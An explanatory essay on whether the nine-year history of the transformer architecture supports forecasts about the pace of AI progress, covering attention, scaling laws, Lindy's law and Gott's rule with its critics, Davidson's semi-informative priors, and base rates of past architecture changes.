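# Does the short history of the transformer justify forecasts about the pace of AI progress?

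## The transformer, the frontier labs and the dispute about their youth

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in June 2017. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes it as the basis of almost all large language models, the programs that learn from huge amounts of text to read, write and converse. In December 2026 the design is nine and a half years old, and some of the companies that build the leading models are younger still. Some forecasters think nine years is too little history to project forward, while others think a trend that has lasted nine years and shows no sign of stopping will probably continue for years more.

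### How a transformer reads a sentence

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple calculations. Training adjusts its settings, called parameters, until the network produces the right outputs. A network's architecture is how its parts connect and what each one computes. Size, data and training method are separate from architecture, so a company can make a model ten times larger, or train it on different text, without changing the architecture.

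Before 2017 the leading architectures for language were recurrent. The best known was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Small learned switches, called gates, control what the summary drops, takes in and passes on. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), the post that announced the new design, illustrates the weakness of recurrence with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." A recurrent network has to carry "bank" forward word by word until "river" settles which kind of bank it is. The more steps a decision takes, the harder it is for the network to learn to make it, so a gap of four words is easy to handle but a gap of four hundred is not.

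A transformer compares "bank" with every other word in one step, through a calculation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, give each word three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the network multiplies its query with the key of every word, which yields one score per word. It divides the scores by a constant so that they don't grow too large for training to work, then converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight, so "river" can count for a lot and "the" for almost nothing. For the whole sentence at once, the formula is

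softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key (64 in the original model) and softmax is the function that makes the weights. A weighted sum ignores word order, so the designers add a signal to each word that marks its position.

The calculation for "bank" doesn't need the result of the calculation for "river", so the two can run at the same time. This mattered a great deal because the chips used to train neural networks do thousands of multiplications at once, and sit partly idle when each step needs the result of the one before. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that an LSTM needs its 999th summary before it can compute its 1,000th, so training time grows with the length of the text. Attention, however, compares every word with every other word, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. For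 this reason, some newer models, called hybrids, use full attention in only some of their layers. The parallel advantage also applies mainly to training, because a transformer still writes one word at a time.

Researchers measure the resources used in training as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Google's earlier LSTM system used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations and scored 24.6 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, which gives higher scores to output closer to human translations. The larger transformer that Vaswani and colleagues trained scored 28.4 with the same number of operations. Its training took three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips.

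### From the 2017 paper to the models of 2026

OpenAI took up the design within a year. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model now called GPT-1. The researchers first trained a transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, a stage called pretraining. They then adjusted the model to particular tasks and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score from 74.7 to 69.1, but this comparison is rough because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve.

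GPT-3 followed in June 2020. It kept the basic design and enlarged it to 175 billion parameters, a figure HISTORY.com's editors give in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The case for building such a large model rested on scaling laws, the measured regularities by which a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the avoidable error, and steady improvement requires compute to keep multiplying. Scaling laws do not show how much a given drop in prediction error improves other abilities, such as programming.

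On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", describing it as a sibling of an earlier model trained to follow instructions (OpenAI, 2022). The new part was a training method that uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model towards more useful ones.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The training is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and whatever led to the successful ones is strengthened. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American high-school mathematics exam with one attempt each, against 12% for GPT-4o, the company's previous model. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on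 each question. Spending more time on each question had played little part in earlier progress. By late 2026 OpenAI's series had reached GPT-6, and Elon Musk's company had reached version 4.7 of its model, Grok.

The companies behind these models are called frontier labs because they train models at or near the best capability of the day. DeepMind started in 2010 and is 16. Google Brain, the team that produced the transformer, started in 2011 and later merged with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI started on 8 December 2015 and turns 11 in December 2026. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in January 2021, which makes it five. According to Quartz, Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers on 9 March 2023, which makes it three. Fortune (2026) reported in February that xAI had merged with SpaceX, so it is no longer a separate company.

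So two of the four labs are older than the transformer, and the younger two started with people who had already worked on AI elsewhere. When Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million of funding, it listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier work, and several of xAI's founders had been at DeepMind.

### What a forecast is about, and where the record starts

A forecast of AI progress may concern how long transformers stay in use, how long capability keeps rising, or how fast it rises, and a forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the airspeed record, which climbed through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better technology took over. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody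 had enough reason to pay for the next technology. A forecaster who correctly predicted when propellers would be replaced would have learned little about when the record would stop rising.

Companies could also still be training transformers in 2050, long after the models had stopped getting much better. Or capability could rise continuously for the next decade, but at half its recent speed. In that case, a forecast that progress would last the decade would be correct, but a forecast of 2030 capabilities based on the recent pace would be too high.

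The length of the record is less definite than it sounds, because it depends on what the forecaster takes to have started.

| What started | Date | Length of record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in its modern form | 2010 to 2012 | 14 to 16 years |
| The transformer | June 2017 | 9½ years |
| Large-scale training of language models | 2019 | about 7 years |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | just over 2 years |

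The longest of these records is about seven times the shortest, and Alexander himself uses more than one. He applies Lindy's law, the rule that the median estimate of how much longer something of unknown lifespan will last is the time it has lasted so far. To estimate how long the present trend will last, he counts from 2019, which he says people "sort of arbitrarily" treat as the start of the "scaling era", and gets seven more years. In a companion essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates when to expect another advance as large as the transformer by counting from 2017, and gets nine years. For an advance as large as deep learning, he counts from 2010 and gets sixteen.

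OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the constraints on scaling up reinforcement learning "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. If so, the years before 2024 may be a poor guide to the years after, which is a reason to base forecasts only on the later period. But a reasoning model is still a pretrained transformer, so a forecaster who starts in 2024 discards seven years of evidence about most of what the model is built from.

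### The case against extrapolating, and the case for continuation

Early on, growth that will level off looks almost the same as growth that won't. The usual model of growth that levels off is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, then bends and flattens. In its standard form, a quantity at 1% of its eventual ceiling is only 1% below the exponential that matches its early growth, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. Few measurements of AI capability could detect a gap of that size. So even if nine years of data fit an exponential, we can't rule out a bend next year, and a better fit to the same data wouldn't help.

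A sceptic can add that progress over the nine years came from several different processes. Larger pretraining runs brought the early gains, training on human ratings made the models useful to the public, and reinforcement learning brought the gains in reasoning. Perhaps each method follows its own S-curve, and the overall trend stayed straight only because a new method arrived each time before the last one ran out. Two or three such cases are weak grounds for expecting another. There is also only one history to study, and it includes only one change in the leading architecture for language, from LSTMs to transformers. Theory does not make up for the lack of data. Even Alexander, who argues for expecting the trend to continue, grants on Astral Codex Ten that nobody really knows why scaling laws work or whether they might stop.

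Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think large language models are the wrong route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities). According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. If either is right, the steady improvement of language models is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because the method that will produce it has no track record yet.

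People on the other side accept that every exponential ends, but they reply that this does not establish when. Alexander collects cases on Astral Codex Ten in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten and it continued: the United Nations on falling birth rates, energy forecasters on solar power and, early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school on the length of task that AI models can complete. He argues that they were right that each trend must eventually flatten, but wrong to expect it to happen around the time they made their forecasts.

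On this view, ignorance weakens the sceptic's case as much as anyone else's. If nobody understands what drives the trend, nobody has grounds for predicting that it will end in the next year or two rather than in ten years, and an end just now would be something of a coincidence. Nothing in the record so far suggests that the trend is ending. In March 2023, when the transformer was less than six years old, Lesiv (2023) wrote in *A Short History of Artificial Intelligence* that larger transformers kept improving "with no evident limit". She was writing for a venture capital firm, which is not a neutral observer, but the models did continue to improve.

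The need for a new architecture might not interrupt the trend either. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that labs have little reason to gamble on alternatives while transformers still improve with extra compute. If that stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs tried out proposals they already had, before growth resumed where it had left off. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says that most of that time went into scaling up and that the computers now exist, so a good idea in 2030 could get a vast training run almost at once.

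So he puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that capability will level off before some particular point. If they claim to understand the process, they should produce a model of it, with figures for data centre growth and algorithmic improvement, and explain where the existing models go wrong. If they don't claim to understand it, he asks why they don't start from Lindy's law.

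## What age alone can tell you

Lindy's law treats a thing's age as evidence of how long it will last, even when nobody understands the thing. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at a similar idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special point in the Wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. In that case the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, between a third of its age and three times its age. It came down twenty years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes the story at the start of an attack on the method. The method is appealing because Gott could make his forecast without a theory of the Cold War, but this is also the main complaint against it.

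### Three routes to one formula

Gott's rule gives the chance that something will last for more than x times its present age from now. Write a for the age and L for the whole lifespan, which nobody knows yet. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction a/L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Lasting more than x times the present age means that L exceeds (1 + x)a, and that happens exactly when a/L is below 1/(1 + x). A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls below 1/(1 + x) with probability 1/(1 + x), so

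P(remaining life > x × age) = 1/(1 + x)

When x = 1 the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age. Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and used it to estimate the total lifespan of the human species at between 0.2 million and 8 million years. His 95% range for the remaining life of anything runs from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age. For the transformer, which is nine and a half years old, that range is three months to 370 years.

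Lindy's law is named after a New York delicatessen and comes from an anecdote about how long comedians' careers last. Under the law, the median remaining life of something always equals its age. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this requires lifespans to follow a power law, specifically a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Something of age a then has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching 2a, 1 in 3 of reaching 3a and 1 in 4 of reaching 4a, the same probabilities that Gott's formula gives.

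In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace reached nearly the same result without assuming that an observer arrives at a random time. An urn holds an unknown mix of black and white balls. Someone draws n times, putting the ball back each time, and always gets white. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of black on the next draw is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The chance that the next m draws are all white is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the median number of further whites before a black is about n.

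It isn't obvious, however, what counts as a draw in a stretch of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), published by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If a draw is a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If a draw is a year, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. As the draws get shorter, the chance approaches 1/2. For a future period x times as long as the past one, it approaches 1/(1 + x), so the corrected form of Laplace's rule is identical to Gott's.

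The mix in the urn never changes, and Ord gets the same power law from a risk of ending that is constant but unknown. Each further year of survival makes the higher values of that risk less likely, so an observer's estimate of the risk falls even though the risk itself hasn't changed. On this reading, seven years of steady AI progress make it less likely that this is the kind of trend that breaks every year or two, but they haven't made the progress any harder to stop.

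Ord also finds conditions under which the effect disappears. If the risk can't fall below some fixed level, a longer past eventually stops implying a longer future. If the risk rises exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life, the effect disappears completely. A trend that needs ever more chips, electricity and money might well face this kind of rising risk.

### Alexander's figures

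Alexander explains the law on Astral Codex Ten with a geyser. A walker who knows nothing about geysers passes a sign giving the time since the last eruption. If the sign reads 100,000 years, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is about one in 900 million by Gott's rule. If it reads ten minutes, the chance is six in seven.

He then gives an AI trend that began in 2019 a 22% chance of ending within two years. Two years is 2/7 of the trend's age, so the chance of it lasting longer is 1/(1 + 2/7), or 7/9. The chance of it ending within two years is therefore 2/9, or about 22%.

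Alexander's companion post on Astral Codex Ten gives a median wait of nine years for another advance as large as the transformer and sixteen years for one as large as deep learning. It also gives 25th percentiles of three and five years. These match the formula, which puts a quarter of the probability below one third of the age (5.3 years for deep learning, rounded to five). The formula also puts a quarter above three times the age, so it gives a one in four chance that the first wait exceeds 27 years and the same chance that the second exceeds 48. Alexander mentions this heavy tail but uses only the early end of the distribution, where the figures sound most urgent.

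It is odd that both posts use the same number, the transformer's age. Under the rule, an older transformer implies both that the present trend will last longer and that the next breakthrough will take longer to arrive. Whether age favors fast progress therefore depends on whether progress needs a breakthrough.

Alexander states the law first as what happens "on average" and later as a median. Under Gott's formula, a trend that has lasted seven years has a median remaining life of seven years but an infinite mean. The chances that it is still running after one, two and three more years are 7/8, 7/9 and 7/10, and the mean remaining life is roughly the sum of that series, which grows without limit.

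Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law in 1982, stated it in terms of the mean remaining lifetime. Ord shows that this version requires a different power law, with exponent 2, and that nothing can satisfy both versions at every age. Under Mandelbrot's version, a seven-year trend has seven years left on average, but the median is only 2.9 years and the chance of it ending within two years is 40%. The median version, which people use interchangeably with Mandelbrot's, gives a 22% chance.

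The formula also gives probabilities only for how long a trend will last, not for how fast capability will rise in the meantime. Alexander applies it to the time before a trend "changes shape", and a trend can change shape by speeding up. His 22% is the chance of any change in shape within two years, so the chance that progress stalls is lower if some of the possible changes are accelerations.

### What to count, and from when

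The table applies Gott's rule to the starting dates already discussed and to two more from Alexander's list of landmark advances: the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers) and the chatbots of 2022.

| Counting from | Age in December 2026 | Even odds of lasting until | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 2085 | 3% | 86% |
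| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 2042 | 11% | 62% |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 9½ years | 2036 | 17% | 49% |
| Large-scale training, 2019 | 7 years | 2033 | 22% | 41% |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 years | 2030 | 33% | 29% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 2¼ years | 2029 | 47% | 18% |

Even without the 1967 row, the chance of an end within two years varies by a factor of four between rows, and the median varies by thirteen years. Part of the spread is legitimate, since the end of deep learning would be a different event from the end of reasoning models. But someone forecasting AI progress in general has to pick one row, and the formula doesn't determine which. Alexander's wording suggests counting from the last time the trend changed shape. If reasoning models changed the pace in 2024, the count starts there, and the right figure is 47% rather than 22%.

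Alexander could also use more of his own list. Counting only from the most recent advance ignores the earlier gaps, but a formula from Sevilla and Erdil includes them. If S events have happened in the T years since the first of them, the chance of no further event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). With a single event, this is Gott's rule. If the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer are the three advances of the transformer's size or larger since 1967, the median wait for another is 15 years instead of nine, and the 25th percentile is six years instead of three, because the list includes a gap of 43 years. The calculation assumes that advances arrive at a steady rate, though the field was tiny for most of those years. It also relies on a short list that Alexander drew up for another purpose, and a proper count of past displacements would be better.

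The rule can also give conflicting forecasts when it is applied both to a trend and to the things the trend depends on. It gives deep learning an 11% chance of ending within two years, the transformer 17%, and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models 47%. If these fail independently, the chance that progress breaks within two years is 61% if it needs all three, but below 1% if any one of them could keep it going alone. Applied directly to the trend since 2019, the rule gives 22%. A forecaster has to know how AI progress works to choose among these numbers, but Alexander recommends the rule to people who think they lack that knowledge.

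Age-based forecasts for the transformer and for the trend can be compatible. If progress can't outlast the transformer, it can't be more likely than the transformer to survive any given period. A trend counted from 2019 meets this condition, since it has even odds of lasting until 2033 and the transformer has even odds of lasting until 2036. A trend counted from 2010 has even odds of lasting until 2042, which makes sense only if progress would continue under a new architecture. Alexander thinks it would, but his reasons concern what labs would do with their computers, not age.

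### Caves against Gott

Caves, a physicist, objects to the step where Gott brings in the Wall's age. Someone who finds a thing in progress, without knowing when it began, can reasonably assume they are equally likely to have arrived at any point in its life, but Gott knew when the Wall went up. Caves argues that knowing the age only rules out total lifespans shorter than that age. The relative chances of the longer lifespans don't change, and must come from what the forecaster already believed about such things. Gott's formula follows only if the forecaster gave a total lifespan T a weight proportional to 1/T², which amounts to having no idea whether the thing lasts for days or for millennia.

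We usually have some idea of how long something will last. Gott's rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and one chance in three of living past 150. In Caves's example, a prisoner knows that poison gas will be released when a timer reaches 30 minutes, and he wakes to see that it has reached 20. The rule gives him two chances in three of having at least ten more minutes, but he knows he has exactly ten.

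In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would stake $2,000 against Gott's $1,000 that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doing so, which meant Gott would gain $3,000 on average across the six bets, but he declined the offer. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet.

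Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected his 95% ranges to hold for at least 22 of all 24 dogs. He also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and the ranges had held in 295 of the 312 cases settled by 2003, or 94.55%. This is a real success, but a limited one, because few outcomes fall outside a range that stretches from 1/39 of the age to 39 times the age. Caves points instead to the long lifespans. Under the rule, the musical *Cats* had a one-in-five chance in November 1999 of running for at least another 68 years. By Gott's figures, it closed less than ten months later.

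The reply about dogs is a problem for anyone who applies the rule to AI, because nobody draws the AI trend at random from a list of trends. People ask about it because its growth is dramatic, and a quantity that multiplies every year reaches any fixed ceiling sooner than one that grows slowly. Gott says that he wouldn't use his rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Interest in AI could also come early, in which case the rule predicts too short a future, or it could come late. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that far more people ask about AI timing as the technology gets closer. If the number of people asking doubles every year until the end, half of everyone who ever asks does so in the final year. The median time left is then one year, whatever the age.

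Laplace's derivation doesn't need a random visitor, so these doubts remove one justification for the formula but not this one. But the derivation does assume that we know nothing about the mix in the urn, and Gott himself accepts that knowing more can improve a forecast. For President Clinton, 127 days into his term, Gott's rule gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Using the record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295, and adding the constitutional limit on terms and the odds of re-election narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton served 2,795 more days, so all three ranges were correct, but the one that used the most knowledge was the most useful.

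Alexander agrees with both men on this principle. He says that the best forecasts come from understanding the process, and he reserves Lindy's law for cases of "true ignorance". Yet his own account implies that the ignorance here is only partial. He says that forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, and that those who model the process expect scaling to continue at its present rate for a few more years.

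Caves combines a known time scale with evidence from age. He sets the yearly risk of ending at age T to (1/T)(T/τ)^β, where τ is the time scale and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to τ. Setting β to 0 gives Gott's rule, and setting it to 1 gives a constant risk. His example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. With a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, and β at a half, the chance drops to 30%. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress had a natural time scale of five years. With β again at a half, the median remaining life of a seven-year trend would fall from seven years under Gott's rule to 4.7, and the chance of it ending within two years would rise from 22% to 27%. Caves adds that current information about the particular case, such as a journal's accounts or a play's ticket sales,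 is usually a better guide than any calculation from age.

### Laplace's rule with some knowledge added

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, Davidson (2021) estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 using only the amount of work that has gone into it and the fact that nobody had built it by 2020. Counting from 1956, when AI became a field of research, that is 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 65/81 chance of 16 more years without it, and so about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

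Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 an even chance of success in their first year. He favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how readily other ambitious technologies have arrived once a serious field set out to build them. His central figure of 1 in 300 amounts to adding one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures to the record, whereas Laplace's rule adds one of each. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%.

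This also makes the starting date matter much less. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate from Laplace's rule from 20% to 43%. Davidson's version with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 rises only from 9% to 12%, because its 99 imaginary failures outweigh the 44 real ones that the later start leaves out. But the answer now depends mainly on the first-year chance, which Davidson admits is a subjective judgement. Averaging over several versions, he arrives at about 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

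A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, calls the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson anticipates this objection and argues that trials are only a convenient way to construct a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take, which can be reasonable even if research doesn't really come in trials. This seems right only if the effort also has a sensible scale, and that again depends on the first-year chance. His 8% is a starting point for someone who has ignored everything AI systems can do, so it is of little help in deciding what to believe in 2026, after several years of evidence about their abilities.

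### More researchers, harder discoveries

Alexander's nine-year wait may be too short, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and the next advance should therefore take longer than the last. He replies on Astral Codex Ten that fields also gain researchers as they age, and that in practice the two effects roughly cancel. In AI the number of researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are beginning to add to the work, so he expects the next advance sooner than Lindy's law implies and calls the law "a useful upper bound".

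Davidson's results give some support to the first part of this. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if trials track the total work done by researchers, and 15% if they track the computing power used in AI development. The last two figures are higher because he expected both quantities to grow quickly. They already allow for increasing difficulty, since each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total and so takes more work than the one before. If discoveries depend on effort, and effort is growing this fast, a rule that counts only years will predict progress that is too slow.

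"Upper bound" is still too strong. The distribution puts a quarter of its probability beyond 27 years, so the most Alexander can mean is that the median wait is no more than nine years. Even this holds only if effort grows faster than difficulty, for which he offers no measurements. If the two grew equally fast, advances would arrive at a steady rate, and the three large ones since 1967 would imply a median wait of about 15 years. If new advances sustain the trend in his other post and arrive faster than Lindy's law implies, then seven years is a lower bound on that trend's median remaining life.

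His argument also holds only if the extra researchers are looking for a replacement. If, as he expects, labs avoid gambling on alternatives while transformers keep improving, most of those researchers are working on transformers, and the effort to replace them may have grown far more slowly than the field.

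## How often one architecture has displaced another

Language modelling has had three standard architectures in about fifty years: n-grams, recurrent networks and transformers. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting how often each possible word followed the last few words in a large body of text, then turning the counts into probabilities. Andrey Markov worked out the mathematics in 1913 by sorting 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants, and Claude Shannon applied it to English in 1948. By 1975 two American research groups were using n-grams to recognise speech. Their weakness is that the number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model of n-word sequences can have 10,000ⁿ − 1 free parameters, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Language Models* (2019), and most of those sequences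 never appear in any text.

Neural networks get around this by learning that some words behave alike. The same survey dates the recurrent language model to 2010 and the LSTM version to 2012, but n-grams stayed in use for years afterwards. In February 2016, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reported that recurrent networks at Google had cut the best single-model perplexity on a billion-word test from 51.3 to 30.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

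Four months later n-grams were still the practical choice for speech recognition. LSTMs took too much computation to train and run, according to *NN-grams* (Damavandi, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), another paper from Google. Its model fed n-gram counts into a neural network. This lowered the word error rate in Italian dictation from 8.8% to 8.2% but made almost no difference to voice search, where the average query was under four words long. The researchers expected their model to lead to more such hybrids. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both of these papers. In mid-2016 he was still trying to improve n-grams, a year before he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, which replaced the LSTM.

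The LSTM was the leading architecture for only a short time. In March 2017, three months before the transformer appeared, *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) listed it as the state of the art for recurrent language models. ELMo, a leading pretrained model of early 2018, still used LSTMs, although *Pre-trained Language Models in Biomedical Domain* (2021) explains that adding layers to them took a lot of computation. Later in 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer. *LLMs4All* (2025) calls its results on language understanding unprecedented.

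### Four fields

Three other fields went through similar changes. Machine translation used phrase-based systems, which combined translations of short phrases learned from existing translations. Image recognition relied on hand-designed features, such as detectors for edges and corners, until convolutional networks learned their own by sliding small filters across the picture. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and treat them much like words. Speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that each produce typical sounds.

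| Field | Architecture | Invention | Usual choice from | Gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | N-grams | 1948 | about 1975 | about 2016 |
| | Recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs | 1997 (LSTM) | about 2016 | 2018 |
| | Transformer | 2017 | 2018 | still in place |
| Machine translation | Phrase-based systems | about 2003 | mid-2000s | 2016 |
| | Recurrent networks | 2014 | 2016 | about 2018 |
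| | Transformer | 2017 | about 2018 | still in place |
| Image recognition | Hand-designed features | 1999 | mid-2000s | 2012 |
| | Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | about 2021, in part |
| | Vision transformer | 2020 | about 2021 | still in place |
| Speech recognition | Hidden Markov models with simple sound statistics | 1970s | 1980s | about 2012 |
| | Deep networks, later LSTMs | 1997 (LSTM) | about 2012 | about 2020 |
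| | Transformer, often with convolution added | 2017 to 2020 | about 2020 | still in place |

The dates for language modelling come mostly from papers published at the time. The others are based on well-known milestones, such as the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or Google Translate's switch to LSTMs in 2016, and some could easily be off by a year or two. The end date for convolutional networks is the least certain, because updated versions later matched vision transformers in several comparisons.

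### From the table to a rate

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Here it is the number of times a field's usual architecture has changed, divided by the number of years in which it could have changed. In language modelling since 1996, just before the LSTM appeared, n-grams led for the first 20 years, LSTMs for the next two and transformers for the last eight. That makes two changes in 30 years, or one every 15 years.

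The total should include the transformer's eight years even though it hasn't been displaced. Without them, we would be counting only the architectures that were displaced, and the rate would rise to two changes in 22 years.

If changes arrive at random at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

With r = 2/30 and t = 5, the chance of at least one change is 28%. It is 12% for two years and 49% for ten. The estimates are the same whether n-grams gave way in 2012 or 2016, because either way there were two changes in thirty years.

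Two events give only a very rough estimate of the rate, though. If changes came once every 124 years on average, there would still be about a one in forty chance of two or more in thirty years. If they came every 4.2 years on average, there would be about the same chance of two or fewer. These rates are the ends of the usual 95% interval, which puts the chance of a change within five years between 4% and 70%. Lindy's law, applied to the transformer's age, gives 34%, and this record is too sparse to distinguish between the two estimates.

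The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 1975 gives two changes in 51 years and an 18% chance of another within five years, while counting from 2012 gives two in 14 years and a 51% chance. The first count includes two decades when n-grams had no working rival and could hardly have been displaced. The second begins shortly before a cluster of changes, which would make change look frequent in almost any record. A reasonable compromise is to start in the late 1990s, when a rival had been proposed but still took too much computation to use.

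A year without a major new architecture should lower the estimated chance of another change only slightly. In *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI*, a discussion from 2022, one contributor thought the most important deep learning news of the previous year was the lack of any shift on the scale of the transformer. The contributor had expected such a shift well before scaling alone reached human-level AI, so its absence was a reason to expect a longer wait. But adding one year without a change to a record of two changes in 29 years lowers the chance of another within five years only from 29% to 28%.

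### Eight changes or two

Including the other three fields seems to solve the problem of the small sample. The table lists eight changes across the four fields. Taking the mid-2000s as 2005 and the 1980s as 1985, it covers 51 years for language modelling, 21 each for translation and images, and 41 for speech, a total of 134 years. Pooling the fields barely changes the estimated chance of a change in a given field within five years, which becomes 26%, but it narrows the 95% interval to between 12% and 44%.

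The calculation overstates the precision because it treats the eight changes as separate events. All four fields switched to neural networks between 2012 and 2016, as fast graphics chips and large datasets made them practical, and then to a single invention, the transformer, between 2018 and about 2021. The table is therefore closer to a record of two events, each counted four times, and the interval should be nearly as wide as it was for language modelling alone.

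Because all four fields now use the same basic design, several displacements could arrive together after a long period with none. A successor that did well in one field would probably be tried quickly in the others. Earlier, when translation and image recognition used entirely different methods, a better image recogniser was of no direct use for translation.

### How large a change has to be

The count also depends on what qualifies as a new architecture. Speech recognition moved from plain deep networks to LSTMs during the 2010s, but the table counts both as one period. In translation, researchers added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, three years before the transformer dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. Someone counting in 2015 might well have recorded a new architecture, while the table records only an improved recurrent network. Today's hybrids will be hard to classify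 for the same reason.

The rate is much higher if it includes advances other than new architectures. Alexander's list of landmarks on Astral Codex Ten has three advances after modern deep learning: the transformer, the chatbots of 2022 and reasoning models. Counting from 2010, three advances in 16 years give a 61% chance of another within five years. Counting only the transformer, the one new architecture of the three, gives 27%. The 61% figure applies to advances in general, and it is easy to quote by mistake in an argument about architectures, where the 27% figure applies.

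*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, puts transformers and reasoning models in the same class of breakthrough. In its slow scenario, such breakthroughs come only "every few years". It counts one major breakthrough, the training method behind reasoning models, in the roughly two years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. At one every two years, the chance of another within five years would be 92%. But transformers and reasoning models arrived seven years apart, and at that rate the chance would be only 51%. The essay says AGI within three or four years would require at least one such breakthrough a year, which is faster than either rate.

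Others think AGI doesn't require a new architecture. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances into incremental work, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning model, and "paradigm shifts" such as pretrained transformers. They score models on ten human abilities, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, 57%. They expect incremental work to close most of the remaining gap, but think continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, will take one standard breakthrough. Khoja gave even odds that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

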